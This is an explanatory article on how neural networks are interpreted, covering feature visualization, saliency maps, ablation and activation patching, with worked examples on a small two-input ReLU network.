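# Feature visualization, saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation, and how they compare with sparse dictionary methods

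## What there is to explain in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the network gives photographs of boats a high score for "boat", or makes a good guess at the next word in a text. Nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows, and reading the weights one by one does not reveal them. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules, or at least to find out why the network produced a particular output.

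Three families of methods for explaining neural networks were developed around image classifiers: feature visualization (from 2009), saliency maps (2013) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (2015). Sparse dictionary methods came later and have been a dominant approach to explaining language models since about 2023. The four can produce different results for the same network and input, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

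### Units, activations and the gradient

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a network as a collection of neurons in successive layers. For a given input, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 1 and −1 and receives the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so its activation is 1. If it receives 1 and 2 instead, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so its activation is 0.

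Neural networks need explaining because they are nonlinear. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the size of each weight would show how much its input counts. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with this linear case before turning to real networks, which are nonlinear.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. In these layers, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a grid of activations called a channel. If the filter matches vertical edges, the channel has high values wherever the image has vertical edges. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network of this type on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers, with 64 channels in the lowest and 256 in each of the others,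 and it outputs one score per class. "Unit" is the general word for a component that outputs a single number or one channel.

Several of the methods use the gradient, a list of slopes giving the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, but these methods hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. In an image network there is therefore one slope for each colour value of each pixel, and a single backward pass computes them all. At a ReLU, the slope passes back unchanged if the neuron's sum was positive and becomes zero if it was negative. The neuron above has slopes of 1 and −1 at the inputs 2 and 1. If the inputs are swapped, both slopes are 0, and a small change to either input does not affect the output. Because the gradient describes only small changes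 around one input, it can be a very poor guide to what would happen if a pixel went all the way to black.

### Transformers, and the choice of unit

Most language models are transformers. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that can be tens of thousands long in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer. The attention layer carries information between positions using parallel heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. The model computes these weights anew for each text. The MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons like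 those above, though often with a smoother curve than ReLU. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A normalization step rescales the vector before it enters each layer. After the last block, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

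Investigators partly choose what counts as a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows any function of the input whose value is a single number, which includes both neurons and directions (fixed weighted combinations of many neurons). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to begin with neurons. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the whole set of activations, undo the rotation in the next layer and get the same output, so no axis would be special. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes that freedom and makes single neurons more likely to mean something. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so this argument doesn't apply to its individual coordinates.

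*Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. If a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, this neuron seems to help represent several. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate these directions.

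### What a unit responds to, and what produced an output

A researcher may want to know what one channel in a photograph classifier responds to in general, across all possible images. Or the researcher may want to know what in a single photograph led the network to label it "boat". Montavon and colleagues distinguish between the two. They use "interpretation" for mapping an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can make sense of, and "explanation" for the collection of input features that contributed to one decision on one example. Most of the literature uses both words more loosely. A set of scores for how much each input or internal component contributed to one output is more commonly called an attribution.

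Feature visualization explains what a unit responds to in general. Network dissection, the method of *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), does this too, by comparing each unit's activity with visual concepts that people can name, such as classes of object. Saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explain a single output. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. They used it repeatedly to adjust a blank image into a synthetic picture of what raises the score, and computed it once at a real photograph to map how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Sparse dictionary methods are applied before either kind of explanation, since they change the set of units to investigate.

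Knowing what activates a unit is not enough to know where it matters, because a unit can be highly active on an image and have almost no effect on the label. This happens when the layers above give the unit little weight for that class or when other units cancel it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.547, across many images, between one strongly activating neuron's activation and its relevance, the share of the output that LRP assigns to it. A single neuron is little evidence of how large the gap usually is, but it shows that the images that activate a neuron most need not be the ones where it contributes most to the output.

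Researchers also differ in what they want to explain. Montavon and colleagues want what they call a functional understanding, which characterizes how the output depends on the input without trying to explain the network's inner workings. Elhage and colleagues want to reverse engineer the computation, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A heatmap over a photograph could fully meet the first aim without revealing anything about how the network computes its output.

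### Interfering with the network

An explanation of either sort predicts what the network would do if something in it were different, so researchers can test the explanation by making that change and observing the result.

Ablation is the simplest way to do so. The experimenter replaces an input or an activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measures how much the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use ablation on a large scale. They pick a set of neurons that supposedly carries out a task, set everything outside it to its average, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. They call this score faithfulness,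 with 1 for the intact model and 0 for the model with everything ablated. The word is also used more broadly for any agreement between an explanation and what the network does, and its meaning depends on how one measures it.

While a language model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can damage all of these together. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. In the procedure Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved value, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this layer by layer shows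 where the model handles the identity of the landmark. With an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source, the same procedure would locate the language of the prompt instead. Lincroft and colleagues patch the layer 20 activation at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" into the same layer of a run on the Colosseum sentence, which changes the prediction from Rome to Paris.

The result of a patch depends on its direction. Suppose a behaviour needs both component A and component B. Restoring A's good value in a run where both are corrupted has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in a good run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough alone, restoring A restores the behaviour, while corrupting A in a good run has no effect because B still works. A null result therefore does not show that a component plays no part. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads,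 which do little until the head that normally does the work is disabled, and they cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A patching result strictly holds only for the kind of prompts used to obtain it.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
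y = h1 − h2

The network's inputs are never negative in the data. The example throughout is x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, which gives h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 2.

Because the inputs are never negative, h1 is x1 + x2. The other neuron, h2, is x1 − x2 when x1 is the larger input and 0 otherwise. When x1 is larger, y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2. Otherwise, y = x1 + x2. In both cases, y equals x2 plus the smaller of x1 and x2. Increasing x1 therefore raises y only until x1 reaches x2, because subtracting h2 cancels any further increase. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a similar ReLU network that computes only the smaller of two inputs.

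Setting the hidden neuron h1 to zero lowers y from 2 to −1. The network never produces that value on its data, which is a common worry about ablation. Setting h2 to zero raises y to 3. If h2 averaged 1 over the data, replacing it with its average would change nothing on this input. Patching can instead copy activations from a run on x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where h1 = 3, h2 = 0 and y = 3. Copying h1 leaves y at 2, since h1 is the same in both runs. Copying h2 raises y to 3, which accounts for the whole difference between the runs. Zero ablation thus has its larger effect at h1, and patching has its only effect at h2. These results are compatible because h1 supplies most of the output, while only h2 differs between the two runs.

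The inputs are harder.

| Change to the inputs | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise x1 by 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise x2 by 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Set x1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set x2 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The arithmetic does not settle whether x1 or x2 matters more. Raising x1 does not change y, which suggests that x1 does not matter, but removing it halves y. Removing x2 reduces y to zero. The two losses are 1 and 2, which add up to more than the total output of 2 because half of that output, the "smaller of the two" term, needs both inputs and is lost when either is removed. One could credit that half to x2, which sets its size here. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is misleading in their own example, since the smaller input has its effect only because the other is present, and they split the credit equally. But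 giving x1 half the credit does not help someone who wants to raise y from its current value.

Feature visualization searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit, such as h2. A saliency map scores x1 and x2 by how fast y changes with a small change in each. LRP passes the output of 2 back through h1 and h2 to give each input a share, with the aim that the shares add up to 2. Sparse dictionary methods replace h1 and h2 with a longer list of learned features, few of which are active on any one input, and researchers study those features instead of the neurons.

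## Feature visualization: making the input a unit responds to most

Feature visualization, or activation maximization, produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. A researcher then looks at the image to judge what the unit responds to. Hubel and Wiesel did something similar with living cells in the 1950s, when they showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit Erhan, Bengio and others with turning the idea into an optimization problem for artificial networks in 2009. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one picture after another, but in an artificial network researchers can use the gradient to work out how to change the picture so that it activates the unit more strongly.

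### Why make an image instead of finding one

The easier approach is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Suppose the top photographs all show a bird on a branch. The unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, and if birds in the collection usually sit on branches, more photographs will not show which. Optimization starts from random noise and uses the gradient to make only changes that increase the unit's activation, so if branches don't increase it, the procedure should not produce one. The main argument of *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is that optimization separates the things that cause a unit's behaviour from those that merely correlate with the causes.

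Optimization also works when the training data is unavailable, and it can produce a more informative image than any in an existing collection. It can target combinations of units as well. When Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and optimized for the sum, they got a black and white mosaic.

They also concede that photographs from a dataset have an advantage, because they show what activates a unit weakly, moderately and strongly, whereas optimization usually gives a single extreme example. The causal claim is therefore only that something in the optimized image activates the unit, and other things might activate it just as well.

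### The objective and the loop

Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on input x, with the network's weights fixed. Feature visualization looks for the input x* at which a(x) is largest:

x* = arg max a(x)

There is no formula for x* in a deep network, so the search goes uphill in small steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and compute a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel.
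4. Add a small multiple ε of the gradient to the image: x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

The search can end on a local peak, but different random starts often lead to similar images, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

The function a(x) can be the activation of one neuron at one position, the total activation of a channel, or a measure of activity across a whole layer. DeepDream (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a layer. Squaring makes the units that are already most active contribute most to the gradient, so optimization exaggerates whatever the layer has begun to detect in the picture.

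For an output class, one can maximize either the logit or the probability. The probability depends on all the logits, and the easiest way to raise it is often to make the other classes less likely. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", since the two antelopes look alike. Probability is the better target for learning what distinguishes a hartebeest, even if the image looks worse.

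### The loop on the small network

In the two-input network, the unit h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has the gradient (1, −1) wherever x1 is larger than x2. Starting at (2, 1) with ε = 0.5, the loop moves to (2.5, 0.5), then (3, 0), then (3.5, −0.5), and h2 goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. The loop never reaches a maximum because h2 can grow without limit. By the third step x2 is negative, which never happens in the data. If the loop starts at (1, 2) instead, the gradient is zero and the input does not change.

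The problem has a solution if the size of the input is limited. Among inputs of length 1 (those with x1² + x2² = 1), h2 has a maximum of about 1.41, at about (0.71, −0.71). If the inputs must also be non-negative, as in the data, the maximum is 1, at (1, 0).

The first answer has a negative x2, which correctly indicates that x2 counts against h2, but the input is impossible. The second answer is a possible input, but a reader who saw only (1, 0) might conclude that h2 detects x1. In fact, h2 detects an excess of x1 over x2, so it is 0 at (3, 3) even though x1 is larger there than at (1, 0).

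The same search gives (0.71, 0.71) for both h1 and the output y. Both equal 1.41 at that input because h2 is 0. At (2, 1), h1 is 3 and y is 2. Two functions can therefore have the same best input and still behave differently on ordinary data. Geirhos and colleagues later tested this general concern about extreme examples on real networks.

### Why the bare loop produces noise

On an image classifier, the loop as written raises the activation but does not give a useful picture. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Starting from a real photograph doesn't help, because a few nearly invisible changes to a picture of a school bus can make a network label it "ostrich". Such pictures are called adversarial examples, and the noise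 seems closely related to them.

An image has many thousands of pixels, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations look like photographs. Training does little to constrain the network's behaviour on the rest, so many strange images can produce high activations. The architecture also contributes. Many networks shrink their grids of activations by skipping positions or pooling neighbours, and Olah and colleagues found that each such step leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the loop repeatedly adds to the image. They think this is an important part of the explanation but do not claim to have a full one.

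### The remedies and what they assume

Most remedies either change the objective to a(x) − λR(x), where R penalizes unnatural images and λ sets the penalty's weight, or change the optimization loop to similar effect. Each relies on an assumption about what images should look like.

**Frequency penalties** reduce differences between neighbouring pixels, which are usually similar. Total variation penalizes these differences directly, while another version blurs the image slightly at every step. Both remove noise but also weaken real edges, which many units respond to. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

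With **random transformations**, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step. Noise that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then stops working, while the unit's real feature is assumed to survive these small movements. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

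With **Fourier parametrization**, the loop adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of waves, some slow (broad areas of light and dark) and some fast (fine detail). In photographs, the slow waves are much stronger, so the method uses a scaling that makes each step change slow waves more than fast ones. Olah and colleagues combined this with a similar change to the colours and found that the images looked much better and took shape faster. The best possible image is in principle the same, but the loop stops long before reaching it, so they could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely.

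**Learned generators** assume much more. Even with the remedies above, an image for "bell pepper" may show pieces of shiny green skin scattered around instead of one pepper. This could mean that the network has learned only local parts. It could also be a side effect of changing pixels separately, since adding another patch of skin is an easy way to raise the activation. In a method from 2016, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The loop then adjusts the code and leaves the drawing to the generator:

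h ← h + ε · ∂a(G(h))/∂h

Here h is the code and G(h) is the image the generator makes from it. The resulting images show whole objects in natural colours. They also closely resemble the photographs that activate the unit most, which brings back part of the problem that optimization was meant to solve.

**Diversity terms** help show the range of inputs a unit responds to, which a single image can miss. The program optimizes several images together and penalizes similarity between them. Olah and colleagues measure similarity by which pairs of channels are active together in each image. For one unit, a single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Photographs supported it, including one of a spoon with a furry colour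 and texture. But the penalty can also add irrelevant details, including eyes, and the method doesn't determine how different the images should be. For the neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies, the images are truly unrelated, which suggests that the neuron is the wrong unit to visualize.

### The dilemma of regularization

Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale from no regularization, which produces adversarial examples, to requiring that the image come from the dataset, which brings back the misleading correlations. In between, a stronger prior gives a clearer picture, but more of the picture comes from the prior. If the generator is good enough, a researcher who sees a whole pepper cannot tell whether the classifier represents whole peppers or the generator just produces them.

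Weaker penalties have the same problem to a lesser degree. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as a prior over images, and a total variation penalty makes that prior favor smooth ones.

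They also generated images for one feature of a vision model while optimizing the images to match a fixed text prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 in all four images shown, but what the images depicted changed considerably as the match to the prompt rose from 4 to 41. A high activation therefore doesn't guarantee that an image's content comes from the feature being visualized.

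### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

Feature visualization became harder as classifiers became larger. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues visualized all the output classes of a vision transformer with the Fourier method. The resulting images had far more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

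MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly by phase, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimizes only the phases. This prevents the image from acquiring too much fine detail overall, and the only transformations still needed are random crops and added noise. The fixed magnitudes are a much weaker prior than a generator, because averages contain no information about particular objects such as peppers or dogs.

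Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers recognized the intended class in the images. For images made from a ResNetV2, accuracy was 82% to 97% with MACO and 20% to 64% with the older Fourier method. MACO images also helped the 174 participants in a separate test predict which of two pictures would activate a unit more, while Fourier images were not significantly better than no images.

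Their ablation shows what is lost when the images are made more realistic. In the table below, plausibility is a distance from real images of the class, and FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of generated images with real ones. In both columns, lower values mean more realistic images.

| Method, on a FlexiViT | Logit reached | Plausibility distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 571.7 | 211.0 |
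| without the transparency mask | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
| also without random crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| also without noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Older Fourier method | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Older method without transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

In the table, the variants with the most realistic images do not reach the highest logits. The fixed magnitudes do not seem to account for all of MACO's advantage, because without crops and noise its images are less realistic, on both measures, than those of the older method with its transformations. Fel and colleagues also caution that if a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an accurate visualization may have to look unnatural and would then score worse.

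### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations in several layers of the network have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. The references are random photographs of the class when visualizing a class, and the image patches that activate the neuron most when visualizing an inner neuron.

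The comparison does not depend on where in the image each activation occurs. For each channel, the program separately sorts the activations of the new image and those of the references, then penalizes the squared differences between values of equal rank. Suppose a channel has the values 4, 1 and 0 on the references, and 4, 4 and 4 on a new image that repeats the same motif everywhere. The squared differences are 0, 9 and 16, so the repetition receives an average penalty of about 8.3, whereas ordinary activation maximization would favour it.

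Top-activating patches can also contain things that often appear alongside what the neuron detects. If animals in the patches usually stand on grass, an image made to match all the activations will include grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore use layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each activation contributes to the target neuron, and match activations multiplied by relevance. In their example, a channel that is active on the background gets almost no relevance for a neuron that detects ears, so the background disappears from the image. For inner neurons, the image can therefore be only as trustworthy as the relevance scores.

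VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images from a ResNet50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, free descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the true class names.

This is good evidence that people can understand the images, but weaker evidence about the network. VITAL uses real photographs of the class, so we should expect its images to bear some resemblance to the class. In another part of the study, participants judged how well the image for an inner neuron matched the patches that activate that neuron most, and VITAL optimizes its images to resemble such patches. However, VITAL compares its images with the references using the network's own activations, so a property of the references that does not affect those activations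 cannot affect the match.

### A distribution instead of a single best image

Zhou and colleagues object to the search for a maximum itself, because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. They look for a whole distribution of images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to natural images, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image, the solution is

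q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where β is larger when the required activation is higher. Every natural image remains possible, but those that activate the unit become more likely.

Suppose the data for the small network consist of (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), all equally common. The unit h2 has the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 on these inputs. With β = 2, the first two inputs each have a probability of about 0.44, and the other two about 0.06. A sample will therefore mostly contain (1, 0) and (2, 1), and in both of these x1 exceeds x2 by 1. This shared pattern describes what h2 computes much better than (1, 0) alone does.

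For real images, p(x) is unknown. Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, and they add the gradient of the activation at every step. They tested the method on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, a recent vision model, and compared it with other methods at about the same activation. Four raters gave its images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared meaning, compared with 1.92 for MACO. It did clearly better than a method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts on one automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.33), but the two scored almost the same on another (6.78 and 6.75).

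Those scores measure clarity, and a diffusion model is built to make clear images. The method defines its prior exactly, which is an improvement on a collection of penalties, but it still relies on a prior. The paper acknowledges that a prior of natural images can favour plausible-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model's response. The method is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimization.

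### Curve detectors: checking the picture by other means

Researchers can treat the picture as a hypothesis and test it in other ways, instead of looking for a perfect prior. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, more thoroughly than anyone had before for such a small group. For each neuron, feature visualization always produced curves at that neuron's own orientation, even with a diversity term that rewarded the images for differing from one another.

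They then looked at how one of the neurons responds to photographs. It is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation, a measure that gives more weight to strong responses. Much of the rest came from images he had labelled as having no curve, but closer inspection showed that many of these contained faint curves.

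Many of the photographs that activate this neuron most show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each activation in the layer below contributed to the neuron's value before the ReLU. That value is a weighted sum, so each contribution is exactly the activation times its weight. When they visualized the contributions for particular photographs, they saw the curves in the image, such as the rim of the clock.

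They also drew their own test images. Simple curves activated the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, and the neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Sharp angles activated it less, and rounding the angle into a curve steadily raised the response. They also rotated images to produce a tuning curve for each neuron, which plots its response against one property of the input. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes tuning curves as a standard tool of neuroscience. Each neuron's response peaked at one orientation and fell off on both sides, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose.

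The strongest check of an interpretation suggested by feature visualization is to rebuild the mechanism. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of a small network by hand to do the same. On drawn curves, the handmade neurons responded roughly as the original ones did over a range of radii and orientations. This would be hard to explain if the original neurons only looked like curve detectors in the visualizations.

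The same work found things that the pictures had not shown. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) confirms these gaps with drawn curves and traces one of them to a curve detector missing from the neurons. In the next layer, one unit looked like an upward curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles, but on photographs it responded to the tops of cups and pans.

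Curves are a favourable case because the neurons are only a few layers from the input and a program can draw curves at any angle and radius, which nobody can do for the full range of "dog fur". Even so, Cammarata and colleagues spent months on work they had expected to take a week. They argue that people can usually grasp the main function of a group of neurons at a glance from visualizations and photographs together. Their results on curves support this, but the cups and pans show why the photographs are needed.

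### Vision transformers and language models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens, but its input is still pixels, so the loop works unchanged. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The images for "ladybug" showed red and black spots in all four models, but the transformer's were more diffuse, with no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. The visualization method may also contribute, since VITAL produced recognizable images from larger transformers. CLIP identified 68% of VITAL's images from ViT-L-16, compared with 4% of MACO's.

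Choosing the unit is also difficult. For the inner layers, Zhu and Cangelosi maximize single coordinates of the transformer's hidden vectors, summed over all patches. As in the residual stream of a language model, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent anything in particular. This is one reason Zhou and colleagues visualize learned dictionary features instead.

This loop does not work for language models, because a word in a text cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. One can compute a gradient for a token's vector, but a small step along it almost always leads to a vector that belongs to no token, and rounding to the nearest token may undo the step. Suppose the small network's only permitted inputs were (2, 1) and (5, 1). From (2, 1), a step with ε = 0.5 leads to (2.5, 0.5), and the nearest permitted input is (2, 1) again. The search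 stays there with h2 at 1, although h2 is 4 at (5, 1). Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

Researchers who study language models therefore rely heavily on real texts that activate a unit strongly, so they still have to separate what drives the unit from what accompanies it. Zhou and colleagues mention one advantage of working with discrete tokens. Each token is already a recognizable piece of language, whereas the meaning of an image is spread over many pixels with no natural divisions.

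## Saliency maps: measuring sensitivity to each input

A saliency map scores each pixel of one image using the gradient, the list of slopes that feature visualization also uses to build its pictures.

The gradient is a good place to start because it is a property of the function the network computes, so nobody has to train a second model or assume what images should look like. It also takes only a single backward pass. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) reports that the alternative of covering up parts of an image one after another can take hours for a single image. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, rather than how much each input contributes to it. To measure contributions, researchers can write down the properties that contributions should have and derive a method from them.

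### The plain gradient

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function, whose weights show how much each pixel counts, approximates its class score S:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute values of w as the map. For a colour pixel, which has three slopes, they kept the largest. The brightest pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these to lie on the object.

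They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, where a program has to draw a box around the object. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background's, and a segmentation program used these to separate the object from the background. The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner, they trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes, so its gradients clearly contain information about where objects are. But the test doesn't show that the pixels on the object produced the score.

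In the small network at (2, 1), h1 has slopes (1, 1) and h2 has slopes (1, −1). Since y = h1 − h2, the gradient of y is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). This gradient is correct for small changes, but it does not show that setting x1 to 0 halves the output.

### Gradient times input

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a slope and a contribution with a model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next euro. If the person invested 10,000 in the first and 100 in the second, however, the first contributes 10,500 to the total and the second only 1,000. Multiplying each slope by its input gives these contributions:

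R_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input to make the maps sharper. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge in the photograph will appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

For the small network, the scores are (2 · 0, 1 · 2) = (0, 2), which add up to y. But they depend on how the inputs are coded. If we subtract 1 from both inputs and change the network to add it back, the input becomes (1, 0). The output is still 2 and the gradient is still (0, 2), but the scores are now (0, 0). *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this effect on handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The plain gradients were identical, but gradient times input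 gave different maps. If black is coded as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

### Two ways to clean up the map

Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), changes what happens at each ReLU on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal arriving from above to be positive:

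signal passed down = signal from above, if the neuron was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

This removes the influence of neurons that lower the output. The resulting pictures are much sharper but, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, they no longer show the gradient. In the small network, the signal arriving at h2 is −1, so the rule blocks it and only h1 contributes. The result is (1, 1), which wrongly suggests that a small increase in x1 would raise y. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both animals. A later section describes randomization tests that raise a related doubt.

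SmoothGrad leaves the gradient as it is and averages it over noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map, n is the number of copies, and each copy has different random noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate at scales too small to matter. When they changed an image too slightly for anyone to see, the slopes at a pixel changed considerably. In the small network, the gradient similarly jumps from (0, 2) at (1.1, 1) to (1, 1) at (1, 1.1). With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average gradients at these points are about (0.44, 1.56) and (0.56, 1.44), which are much closer together.

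About 50 noisy copies of the image were enough, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye on 200 random images and found them consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide pixels that matter.

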